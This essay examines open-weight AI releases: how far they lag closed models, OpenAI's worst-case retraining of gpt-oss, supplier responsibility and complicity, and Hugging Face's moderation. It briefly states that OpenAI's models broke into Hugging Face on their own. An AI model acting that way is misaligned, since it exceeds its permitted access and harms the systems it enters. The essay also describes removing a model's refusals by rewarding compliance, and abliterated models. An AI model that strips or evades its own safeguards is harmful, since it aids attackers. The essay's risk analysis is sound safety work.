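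Epoch AI gets a similar answer with its own index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average, or eight points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and seven points. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag has widened slightly since October 2025.

The lag can differ widely between skills, which an average doesn't show. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly. For cybersecurity, which matters much more here, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of a few months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. None of these figures measures biological danger, and public tests may understate the lag if developers train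 open-weight models specifically for those tests.

If closed companies' safeguards worked perfectly, they would delay misuse of a new capability by roughly four months. That is enough time to fix many software weaknesses if the companies warn the people responsible for the software, but far too little to develop and distribute a vaccine.

Open-weight developers affect the lag because each decides when to publish. Z.AI gave outsiders access to GLM-5.3 in stages. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings, then more people got access, including through a paid interface, and Z.AI released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Staged release delays everyone who needs the weights, including researchers, but it gives defenders a head start.

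Even with the weights, running the largest models takes expensive hardware and retraining them takes skill, so at first the danger comes mostly from well-resourced groups. But once one such group has published an abliterated version, which is modified so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, everyone else can download it or use it through somebody else's server.

### OpenAI tries to make its own model dangerous

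Before OpenAI published its open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it tried to find out what a determined attacker could do with the larger one. Developers had often tested only whether a model refused dangerous requests, which is a poor test for weights that anyone can retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had expertise in machine learning and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

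They first trained gpt-oss with rewards for complying with unsafe requests, until it hardly ever refused. They then trained it further in biology and hacking. For biology, they let it browse the web during training and gave it specialist data. They also used o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, to insert mistakes into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the hardest puzzles and five small simulated networks for the final evaluation.

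Testing only the released version of gpt-oss would have been misleading. It scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the retrained version did better than human experts. But the retrained version remained below expert level at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even after extra training for that task.

The table compares the retrained gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with a version of o3 that OpenAI made for testing, which did not refuse dangerous requests.

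| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About equal to Moonshot's Kimi K2 |
| Questions about protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Long written answers about threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | Similar | Three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing |

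SecureBio is a non-profit that works on biological risks, so its tests are some check on OpenAI's own. In hacking, the retrained gpt-oss also did worse than o3. OpenAI considered o3 below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, "High" means a model can give novices enough real help to create a known biological threat.

OpenAI then used these results to consider two questions, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to High capability. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the company's own attempt had not done so. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

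The answer to the first question is the better reason for releasing the model. The second question uses a post-AI baseline, so its answer alone would have justified the release only because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had already released open models. OpenAI's decision was sound partly because it did not rely on that comparison alone.

The comparison probably also slightly overstated how much risk gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other companies' models. The worst versions of those models were probably more dangerous than their scores suggest. But the tests could underestimate the absolute danger of gpt-oss. An attacker with more money or better data might produce a more dangerous version, and better training methods published next year will make the worst version of a model already on thousands of computers more dangerous. Choosing answers by a vote among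 more copies of the model did not raise its scores, which is reassuring about that simple technique, but others might still work.

A high score on a written test is also weak evidence that a model would help someone build a working weapon. Experiments where novices do real laboratory work, some with a model and some with only the internet, would provide better evidence. But their results go out of date quickly, because the experiments take a long time to run and test the models that existed when they started.

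In August 2025, gpt-oss did not beat o3 even after worst-case retraining, which was reassuring. But by June 2026 an open-weight model had matched GPT-5.4, so a supplier can't reuse that result for a current model. Tse and colleagues would require worst-case retraining before an open-weight release. They would also set a lower threshold for danger than for a closed model, because the developer can't add safeguards to an open-weight model later.

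### Disagreements about facts and about baselines

More than 70 companies had signed the July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights when CBS News counted, and over a hundred had signed by the time Astral Codex Ten published *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Dario Amodei, who did not sign, replied in a blog post a few days later.

They disagree mainly on a factual question, whether open models help defenders more than attackers. The signatories expect people who can inspect and test a model to find faults and develop safeguards faster. Amodei wrote that it was "at least as likely" that the opposite would happen. He accepts that open models also strengthen defenders, but thinks attackers have a large advantage in biology, because a capable enough model could help turn a virus into a weapon quickly while defences would take years even in the best case. The evidence from Hugging Face's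 investigation supports the signatories on cybersecurity but has no bearing on viruses, so the signatories could be right about cybersecurity and Amodei about biology.

They also disagree about how much protection a closed model offers, which is the baseline for judging an open release. In the month before the CBS News report, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. Nobody could have done this for a model running on the users' own machines. The case is good evidence that monitoring works at least sometimes, and that an open model of the same ability would add risk. But it doesn't show how many such users Anthropic missed, and an open release adds less risk when the closed model's safeguards are less reliable.

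Supporters of open weights also argue that bad people will get such models anyway, since the best ones are Chinese. This is mainly an argument about the baseline. An American supplier that compares its model with GLM and Kimi will find that it adds little risk, whereas a critic who starts from a world without AI will count all the risk that the three models create. The two could reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed on every test score. Amodei doesn't think a ban on American companies using Chinese models would help, because it would apply to "legitimate US businesses", and terrorists are unlikely to be among them. He would rather restrict China's access to advanced chips and require safety tests for all powerful models, whatever their origin or licence.

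The AI Frontiers guest essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures, such as checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, can't reduce. It compares reliance on a few closed providers to feudalism, with workers and public agencies renting "their digital plows". It also notes that developers had already made tens of thousands of adapted models from each of several open-weight families.

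According to the essay, there was little evidence that open models materially increased catastrophic risk over the existing baseline, because even the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. That was a reasonable reading in August 2025 but is a poor basis for a decision now, at least in cybersecurity. The essay's argument about the burden of proof holds up better. People who regard freedom to use AI as the normal state will want evidence before restricting it, while those who think first about a release being permanent will want evidence before allowing one, and no experiment can settle that disagreement. In practice, though, the essay's position is closer to Amodei's than it sounds, since it accepts that governments could require outside evaluations before a release if necessary.

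AI companies have a financial interest in how this risk is judged. Critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to protect itself from cheaper competitors. OpenAI signed the letter but, according to The Decoder, is still lobbying against open weights. These interests are a reason to prefer published tests to anyone's assurances, including OpenAI's about gpt-oss.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is worried about AI but neutral about open weights. He thinks closed frontier models are about six months ahead of open ones, so if the leading companies learn to control their models, they will have that long to warn everyone and prepare. He also expects governments to act after the first serious incident, regardless of what activists say beforehand. He thinks hacking would cause some expensive disasters and then a panic, but not the collapse of the internet. He notes that most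 bioterrorists have been incompetent and that the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so society would get a warning while the attacks were still small.

Alexander acknowledges the best objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody might attempt an attack in between. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, or three years if each doubling takes four months. If attempts occur at random, once every three years on average, the chance that none occurs in that time is about 37%. These rates are invented, but if the real ones are similar, relying on a warning would be a large gamble. Alexander answers that AI would probably also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking would alarm governments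 in any case.

Someone who fears loss of control above all else could accept even a release that is expected to cause deaths. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies examine and retrain a capable model, and may make the public take AI more seriously. Suppose open releases raise the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people by 0.2 percentage points. On average, that would kill 40,000 more people a year. If the resulting research lowers the yearly chance that AI kills everyone by only 0.01 percentage points, it would save about 800,000 people a year on average. These figures are also invented, and nobody can measure a change in risk as small as 0.01 percentage points. If the releases instead raised the chance that AI kills everyone, they would make both dangers worse. They are more likely to raise it once an open-weight model can substantially speed up AI research,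 or copy itself to new computers and keep itself running there.

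## Is a supplier responsible for what others build with its tools?

Even a reliable estimate of added risk would not settle who is responsible for it. For example, WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, was reportedly based on EleutherAI's GPT-J. Someone who asks whether EleutherAI is responsible for WormGPT could be asking whether EleutherAI helped cause it, whether EleutherAI is to blame for it, or whether EleutherAI has a duty to do something about it now.

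If the reports are right, EleutherAI helped cause it, because the seller started from its weights. Whether EleutherAI is to blame is more doubtful, because although it expected some misuse in 2021, it had good reason to think that such a weak model would do little damage. Any duty it has now is limited, since nobody can recall the weights. A duty can exist without blame. If a stranger hides malicious code in a free library, the maintainer should warn users as soon as she finds out, even though she did nothing wrong.

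According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people also confuse responsibility with liability, which is mostly about who must legally pay compensation. Some philosophers discussed there prefer to ask which duties come with a person's role rather than whom to punish. That approach suits catastrophic risk, because compensation is worth little after a large enough catastrophe.

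People arguing about suppliers often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. For example, a critic might show that a dataset was used to build a dangerous model and conclude that the dataset's makers are to blame. Suppliers make the same mistake when they argue that they were never to blame for publishing a model's weights because they can't control what people now do with them.

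### Does responsibility follow control?

In the summer of 2026 Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argued that rules for AI should apply where harm occurs. "We don't regulate steel, we crash-test cars," he wrote in a post quoted in The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. He likened model weights to steel because they are raw research output with no user and no interface. He likened companies that sell access to a model over the internet to makers of engines and parts. These companies have contracts with their customers and can watch for abuse, so governments can hold them to standards. Applications are the cars, and he argued that a hiring tool, for example, should obey employment law whether it runs on an open model, a closed one or a spreadsheet.

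Delangue thinks rules about model weights would do the most damage, because everything else depends on the weights. Such rules would hurt a laboratory that adapts an open model to study rare diseases, for example. The Next Web calls the argument self-serving, since his company, Hugging Face, distributes the weights he wants governments not to regulate.

The argument is weak because steel is a poor comparison for model weights, not because the argument is self-serving. A carmaker has to design and build a car from steel before anyone can drive it, whereas anyone with Ollama can run a downloaded model immediately. In an interview with Turing Post, Delangue compared open weights to an engine and closed services to a whole car. He was talking about performance, not regulation, but an engine is the better comparison, and in his own scheme engine makers have duties.

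Dries Buytaert, who founded Drupal, a free program for running websites, defends a more careful version of the same idea. In Buytaert's *Responsibility follows control* (2026), people answer for the choices they controlled, wherever they sit in the chain:

- The developer of a model controls its training, testing and release.
- A hosting platform controls which files it checks, what it tells users about a model's origin, and which access limits it offers or enforces.
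- A company that builds a product controls which data and tools the model can reach, and whether a person must approve its actions.
- Users control whether they deliberately misuse it.

A model can write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if somebody has given the system permission to run it. Similarly, Drupal's developers are not responsible for a fraudulent website merely because its owner built it with Drupal, but they are responsible for how they handle privately reported security holes. They keep a report quiet while they prepare a repair, then publish the repair and tell site owners to upgrade.

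Buytaert also uses cars as a comparison, but he includes the bars that serve drivers. American states set alcohol limits for drivers, and they also license bars. In many states, a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts somebody. Although the bar doesn't control the driving, it can see that the customer is drunk and refuse to serve another drink.

Another reason not to put every duty on whoever builds the final product is that a business using an AI system may be unaware of risks that others created earlier (*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026). Its suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not know about the risks themselves. Some risks arise only when components from different suppliers are combined. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while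 leaving most of it with the business that uses the system.

### Can a supplier give its responsibility away?

A supplier that publishes model weights is responsible for the decision to publish, because it had full control over the weights until then, even though it has almost none afterwards. Responsibility can't depend only on present control, or a supplier could escape it by giving up control. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car, but we blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

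Buytaert accepts that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release could be "the last moment ...". He would still let a government block a release only if it were clear that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, though he expected one eventually.

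His test uses existing tools, including AI, as its baseline, so many small additions could each pass. He also designed it for governments, which need strong evidence before they stop someone else from publishing. A supplier deciding whether to publish its own model can reasonably act on weaker evidence, because waiting doesn't take away anyone's freedom to publish.

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, studied a group that had given up control in this way. They interviewed 11 members of an open-source project that makes software for deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. The interviewees were all men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and included developers, moderators and users. The project publicly opposed using its software to make pornography without the subject's consent. Such pornography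 made up 96% of online deepfakes in a 2019 count cited in the paper.

The project's leaders had published the code under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use it for any purpose, a right that free-software activists call Freedom 0. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022) explains that such licences are meant to remove developers' control over how their software is used. One leader lamented in an interview that people were free to use the software and "we can't do anything about that". He had helped choose the licence, but by then he was largely right, because changing it would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors.

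Others said that deepfakes would have spread without them, or compared themselves to a paint company, which nobody blames for an offensive picture. Yet they still had some influence. They refused technical help to anyone making pornography and banned people who asked for it. One member thought that a built-in filter would deter many misusers, because most only wanted the result and could not remove it from the code.

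A supplier that can't recall a release still controls later ones. One leader, for example, sometimes learned about pornographic uses of his program from crash reports. He told the interviewer that he tried not to read those details, but he used the reports to improve the program. He was therefore choosing to give these users a better version.

Widder and colleagues chose this project because its members were unusually willing to discuss ethics, so we can't infer from their 11 interviews how common such reasoning is. The interviews do show how easily people forget they once had a choice.

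### When everybody did only a small part

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. One wrote the advice, another signed the order and a third carried it out, and each can point to the others. Thompson did not conclude that nobody was responsible. According to *What's my role?* (2024), which applies his ideas to safety-critical AI, he wanted separate bodies to provide oversight and different people to hold conflicting responsibilities. At an AI company, this could mean that the team that wants to publish a model doesn't also decide whether it is safe.

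The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in the 1990s. She thought people escaped accountability for software partly because many of them had worked on it, and partly because they treated faults as inevitable, blamed the computer, or claimed ownership of a program while refusing liability for it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients. Many people had contributed to the failures.

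Even more people contribute to an AI system than to a radiation machine, and they work for organisations that may never have heard of one another. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems, 26 of them men, from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects on four continents. Nearly all worked on one component of a larger system. They readily agreed that AI could do harm, but almost always thought someone else should deal with it, usually someone outside their own team.

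Their reasons depended on where they worked in the supply chain. One person who made general-purpose tools compared himself to a seller of pipe-making machines. If a customer used the pipes as gun barrels, he didn't know how he could prevent the harm, "because I didn't make the gun". Another had built a demonstration of machine translation from open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because other people had written it, and he left the client who would deploy the system to deal with any bias in the translations. Further down the chain, a technical lead at a virtual-reality company with military clients was glad that colleagues dealt with customers, since this let him "turn a blind eye" to some of the social questions.

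Software engineers divide programs into modules so that each person can work on one part without understanding all the others. Large programs would be almost impossible to build otherwise. Widder and Nafus argue that engineers also learn to treat the people affected by a program as outside their module. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another.

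But some of the 27 did act. One team left out parts of its tools that would have made it too easy to turn face detection (finding a face in a picture) into facial recognition (identifying whose face it is). Anyone could still have trained a recognition model, but with more work. Another engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers, saw that they worked from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and realised that her team's system would record their breaks as idleness. The team gave the project low priority until the client went away. Widder and Nafus suggest that engineers ask what their work makes easier or harder, instead of whether they have full control. That is a much more useful question for suppliers, because they nearly always have some control, though never full control.

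Neither study can show how much harm the interviewees contributed to. The researchers found participants through public email addresses, personal contacts, paid services and recommendations, and people may describe their own conduct too favorably. But the studies are fairly persuasive evidence of how responsibility gets lost, because 27 people all placed it elsewhere.

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint project are accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference each person makes. Thousands of Allied airmen took part in the bombing of Dresden in 1945. The city would still have burned if any one of them had stayed behind, but each man meant to do his part in bombing it. On this view, a supplier can't escape responsibility merely by showing that someone else would have supplied the same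 thing.

Kutz's argument gives little reason to blame EleutherAI for WormGPT, because EleutherAI and the seller had no project in common. It has more force where people deliberately work together to make AI more capable. Biderman told the American senators that open research drives AI progress, which describes something close to a joint project. If that project foreseeably makes AI harder to control, those who knowingly take part share some of the responsibility. Shared participation is therefore a better basis for the charge of acceleration than for the charge of proliferation. But it doesn't make everyone whose work a frontier laboratory uses responsible. For example, a volunteer who repairs a matrix-multiplication routine for weather forecasters doesn't join OpenAI's project when OpenAI downloads the new version.

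### How complicit is each supplier?

Kutz's principle counts both a bomber pilot and an airfield cook as participants, but they deserve different amounts of blame. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for humanitarian organisations, and the philosopher Robert Goodin developed a way to compare such cases in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Aid workers faced an especially painful form of the problem after the Rwandan genocide, when those who fed refugees in the camps were also feeding killers who had fled with them.

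For Lepora and Goodin, a helper's blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the helper is for helping, how much the help contributes, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A helper can deserve blame without sharing that purpose. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of notes on their book, responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily and knew both that they were contributing and that the result would be wrong. Contribution depends partly on how essential the help was, how close it was to the wrong, and whether the helper could reverse it.

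They judge help by what people could have expected beforehand. Luck therefore doesn't excuse a supplier whose reckless release causes no disaster, and a careful supplier isn't to blame for a freak accident.

The scores below rate suppliers on four of these factors. They run from 0 (none) to 3 (very high) and are rough judgements. "Closeness" means how few other people's decisions stand between the supplier and the harm.

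| Supplier | Knowledge of the harm | Closeness | How essential the help is | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general library, such as PyTorch | 1: some of its many users will do harm | 1: others must build, train and misuse a model | 2: alternatives exist, but switching is slow | 0 |
| A dataset of web text, such as the Pile | 1: developers will train models on it, but which ones is unclear | 1: others must train and misuse a model | 1: rich developers can replace it | 0 |
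| Published weights near the frontier | 2: tests can show what the model could do | 2: a user can run it at once | 2: more if nobody has published an equal, less if somebody has | 0 |
| A platform that keeps hosting a model it knows people are misusing | 3: somebody has reported the misuse | 2: the user downloads the model directly, or 3 if the platform runs it | 1: copies may exist elsewhere | 0 |

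Adding up the scores in each row would be a mistake, because a high score in one column can't always make up for a zero in another. If a supplier could not have known about a harm, it isn't to blame for it, however essential its help was. Multiplying the scores would reflect this better, but they are too rough to justify the arithmetic.

The suppliers in the two upstream cases deserve little blame, although some makers of datasets know more than others about the likely consequences of their work. EleutherAI knew that its text would help to train large language models, and its founders thought that AI might cause a catastrophe. It therefore deserves more blame than an archive that collects web pages for historians, but its contribution to any particular harm was still small and indirect.

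Published weights are the hardest case to score, because what a developer knows about their dangers depends partly on whether it checks. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be dangerous before publishing it, and so learned more about what it was releasing than a company that had tested nothing. If blame depended only on what a supplier actually knew, the company that tested nothing would be less to blame. "Knowledge" therefore has to include whatever a supplier could reasonably have found out. The same standard applies to the deepfake developer who preferred not to read his crash reports.

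Whether a supplier of AI tools acted voluntarily matters less than it does for an aid worker faced with starving people. EleutherAI had promised CoreWeave that it would publish its model weights, but nobody forced it to make that promise.

Hugging Face has been close to the fourth case, though over fake sexual images rather than catastrophic harm. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users uploaded more than 5,000 models designed to imitate real people after another platform, Civitai, had banned them. Shortly before publishing *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer sent the company a list of links. The company replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke its rules, and asked for reports of any. When the article appeared, Hugging Face had not banned the most prolific uploaders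 whose accounts Transformer had reviewed.

A company that hosts millions of models can't know what each one is for, so general awareness that misuse happens deserves a score of 1 or 2. But if the company has been given a list of links to specific models, has had time to check them, and leaves the models up, it knows what it is distributing.

In July 2026 AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) made it harder for Hugging Face to claim it didn't know how people used the tools it hosted. The researchers set up their own image-editing tools on Hugging Face Spaces, where people can run models in the browser. They didn't advertise the tools for sexual purposes, but 73% of the requests were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) asked for a real or apparent person to be undressed or sexualised. Two days after the report, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Delangue, in a letter published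 by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), asking what the company had done about such "foreseeable harm". She noted that Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a gap in some tools' safeguards and said it was working on it.

Spaces also undermine Delangue's comparison with steel. Weights in a file may have "no user, no interface, no deployment", as he put it, but a Space has all three, so whoever runs one is more like a carmaker than a steel mill.

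The platform's help may be more essential than its low score suggests. A few models and platforms account for a disproportionate share of the pornographic AI videos online, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). The paper singles out the open-weight video model Wan 2.x and its variants, which people largely get from a small number of sites. People who can't find a model on one site could look on another, but if so many rely on the convenient source, removing it would probably stop some of them.

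The table leaves out the severity of the harm, which can reverse the ranking. A platform that knowingly hosts a tool for digitally undressing people scores higher on knowledge than a company that publishes weights near the frontier. But if the company had good reason to think its model could help someone start a pandemic, it would deserve far more blame than the platform, even with lower scores in all the other columns. If the danger was real but remote, the comparison depends on how likely it looked at the time, which is difficult to estimate in marginal-risk studies.

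### Would this also condemn makers of compilers and textbooks?

Many programmers will feel that this argument would also justify restricting ordinary programming tools. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, a French company that publishes open-weight models, made this objection in a 2023 statement quoted by Willison (2023). People can write malware in the programming language C, but governments ban the malware, not the language. He thought that language models were just a more abstract tool for programming computers, and that nothing in their behaviour justified different rules.

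Providing essential help is not enough to make a supplier blameworthy, as compilers show. A compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run. Much of the world's malware has passed through one, so compiler makers would score at least as high on essential help as any supplier in the table, yet no sensible person blames them for the malware.

Widder and Nafus raise the same problem with their own argument. They ask how engineers should choose compilers and other basic tools if they give up modular thinking and take responsibility for the whole chain. They leave the question open, but suspect that some supposedly generic tools are generic only for the people those tools already serve well.

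Lepora and Goodin's factors explain most of the difference. The maker of a compiler knows only that some users are criminals, and has only a distant connection to their crimes. Roughly the same is true of PyTorch, so the objection succeeds for general-purpose software libraries. It also mostly succeeds for ordinary web text, which is more like a public library than a weapon.

Mensch's comparison of models to compilers fails for sufficiently capable models. An attacker using a compiler must already know how to write the malware, whereas a capable model can supply that knowledge and do more and more of the work. The comparison was fair when Mensch made it, because language models then mostly answered questions. Since then, OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face on their own.

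Textbooks are a closer comparison, since they also teach skills and can't be withdrawn once published. But a textbook is the same for every reader, whereas a capable model might diagnose a particular user's failed experiment. We also don't treat all texts alike. A physics textbook helps everyone who studies physics, including the occasional bomb-maker, but a tested design for a nuclear weapon has few other uses. Being unable to withdraw a publication adds to the danger only if its contents are already dangerous.

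In comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, Hugging Face compared models built specifically for harassment or fake sexual images to malware, and most other open-weight models to ordinary software. A general model that is excellent at hacking is harder to classify, because it has many legitimate uses, like the C programming language, but can also do an attacker's job, like malware. Such a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools.

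The objection is stronger against the charge of acceleration. If PyTorch's developers are partly responsible for helping laboratories towards AI they can't control, then so are the suppliers of compilers, processors and electricity. The best answer is that some supplies serve the dangerous activity much more specifically than others. A power station serves everybody, whereas EleutherAI wrote GPT-NeoX specifically to train large language models and could foresee that others would use it that way. EleutherAI could still argue that its contribution was modest, because the code it built on was already public.

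What a supplier should do also depends on how burdensome and effective a precaution would be. PyTorch's maintainers could not investigate everyone who downloads it, and a determined laboratory would get a copy anyway. A developer deciding whether to release the weights of a near-frontier model has only that model to test, and can delay the release.

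## What can a hosting platform see and stop?

Unlike the maintainers of a free library, a hosting platform such as Hugging Face stores the model, can see which account uploaded it, and can take it down. How much harm the platform can prevent this way depends on what its staff can learn about a model from its files, and on what happens to copies that people have already downloaded.

### From upload to removal

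Anyone with an account can upload a model to Hugging Face. The platform scans the files for malware because some older formats for storing weights can hide code that runs when somebody opens the file. The scan protects downloaders' computers, but it doesn't test what the model can do. A model that gave accurate advice on making nerve gas would pass the scan, since its weights are only numbers.

Hugging Face also encourages uploaders to write a model card, a page explaining what the model is for, how it did in tests and what could go wrong. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues found that of 456,545 ready-to-use models on the platform in June 2024, 15.9% had some evaluation and only 2.2%, or about 10,000, had any documentation of risks. Many of the others were probably experiments that hardly anyone downloaded, and the count leaves out models behind access gates,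 so documentation may be more common among the models people use.

In an analysis of 7,902 open-source models, developers who evaluated their models were much more likely to document risks. But among 789 models on Hugging Face's main leaderboard for language models, those with higher scores were less likely to have risk documentation. This is worrying because more capable models can usually do more damage. The leaderboard ranked models by accuracy, so documenting risks didn't improve a model's rank. An internal Hugging Face study also found that people considered the risk section the longest and hardest part of the model card to complete.

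The uploader can also choose a licence. Hugging Face has promoted a family of licences called OpenRAIL, which forbid certain uses, such as trying to predict who will commit crimes. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) cites a count in which the share of the platform's models under these licences rose from 0.54% to 9.81% in about four months. Hugging Face can remove a model that breaches its licence, though the results can be odd. In 2023 it took down a model that apparently simulated China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing, because the licence of the underlying software prohibited "religious and political activities". In 2021 GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing platform, received a request to remove similar tools under Chinese law and apparently left many of them online.

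An uploader can put a model behind a gate that requires people to log in, accept terms and share their contact details. In 2023 Hugging Face did not verify those details, and Gorwa and Veale suggest that such a gate may be more "friction theatre" than protection. An uploader can also limit access to people on an approved list, as Meta did for LLaMA 2, but this works only until one of them shares the file. Meta had offered the first LLaMA only to researchers, and somebody soon put it on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

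Once a model is public, Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report problems. Its staff can respond by labelling the model as unsuitable for some audiences, making it harder to find, stopping visitors from trying it in a browser, or blocking access to it. Under a policy from June 2023, they consider where the model came from, how its developer has handled it and how people have used it. The policy also restricts content that promotes "weapons development". This rule is useful against an uploader who advertises a model for making weapons, but much less useful against a general model that is very good at biology.

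### Storing a model and running it

When somebody downloads a model, Hugging Face can record the download but can't see what happens afterwards. The user may summarise medical papers with the model, retrain it to write malware, or connect it to other software. Even a platform that reviewed every upload perfectly would miss harm that arises only when a user combines a model with other software.

When Hugging Face runs a model on its own machines, the requests pass through its systems, whether they come from visitors trying the model in a browser or from businesses paying for its Inference Endpoints service. The company can then filter requests, refuse some and close the accounts of people who keep trying, much as OpenAI does with its closed models. Similarly, AI Forensics could count the requests to undress people only because it had set up the image-editing tools itself.

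A filter that blocks dangerous requests will also block many innocent ones, because dangerous requests are rare and often look innocent. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a filter blocks 90% of attackers' requests and 1% of everybody else's. Out of a million requests, it would block 90 of the attackers' 100 and about 10,000 innocent ones, so more than 99% of the blocked requests would be innocent. These figures are invented, but any filter for rare misuse has this problem. A platform can reduce it by having staff review the blocked requests, but this takes time and means reading customers' messages.

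A platform that refuses to run a model but still offers its weights for download stops only people who can't or won't run it themselves. That may be worthwhile for a tool that attracts thousands of curious visitors, but it would hardly delay a well-organised group.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a video

Gorwa and Veale give two reasons why moderators can't judge a model by inspecting its file, as they can judge a video by watching it. First, a model contains material that isn't visible in the file. GPT-J, for instance, memorised at least 1% of its training text. Second, a model can combine facts from different places into something that appeared nowhere in its training data, such as a profile of a private person. To find such material, a moderator has to guess which questions will bring it out.

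The other reason is that people can use a model for purposes its developer never considered. Gorwa and Veale write that moderators can judge a model by what its developer intended, by what people have already done with it, or by what people could do with it. Intentions are the easiest to check, because the model card often states them. The platform has to follow events elsewhere or depend on reports to learn about actual misuse, and somebody has to test the model to learn about possible misuse.

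For catastrophic risk, the platform has to consider possible misuse, because the first evidence of actual misuse might be the catastrophe itself. The platform also can't rely on the developer's intentions, since the developer of a dangerous model may have meant only to make it good at science. But testing a model's potential for misuse thoroughly is expensive. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to see how dangerous it could become, it needed specialist data, a large computing budget and its own experts.

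Hugging Face could not do this for three million models. Even an automatic test that wrongly flagged only 1% of them would produce 30,000 false alarms. But few organisations publish models near the frontier, so the company could ask each of them for its test results before listing a new model. A developer that objected could publish somewhere else, so the request would work better if the other large platforms made it too.

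Models that are good at hacking are especially difficult to moderate, and GitHub has faced a similar problem with ordinary software. In 2021 it removed code showing how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, which criminals were already attacking. Security researchers objected because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available, so that others can test their own systems. After consulting users, GitHub adopted a narrower rule aimed at cases where attackers use its servers to deliver malware. That rule makes sense for code that exploits flaws people can fix, but it would be too narrow for a model that keeps finding new ones.

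### GPT-4chan

In June 2022, before it had any detailed rules, Hugging Face removed GPT-4chan, in one of its first well-known removals. Yannic Kilcher had made the model by training GPT-J on 4chan posts, and had used it for more than 30,000 bot posts on 4chan. After he uploaded it to Hugging Face, visitors could download it with one click or try it in the browser. A graduate student who gave it harmless tweets to continue got a racial slur on the first attempt. On the third, the model continued a sentence about climate change with an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

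Three days after the upload, Clément Delangue, the chief executive, wrote on the model's public discussion page that the experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate", but he was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser version and the one-click deployment. His staff eventually blocked access altogether because, one of them explained, they had found no licence or gate that would limit the model to research. An anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool".

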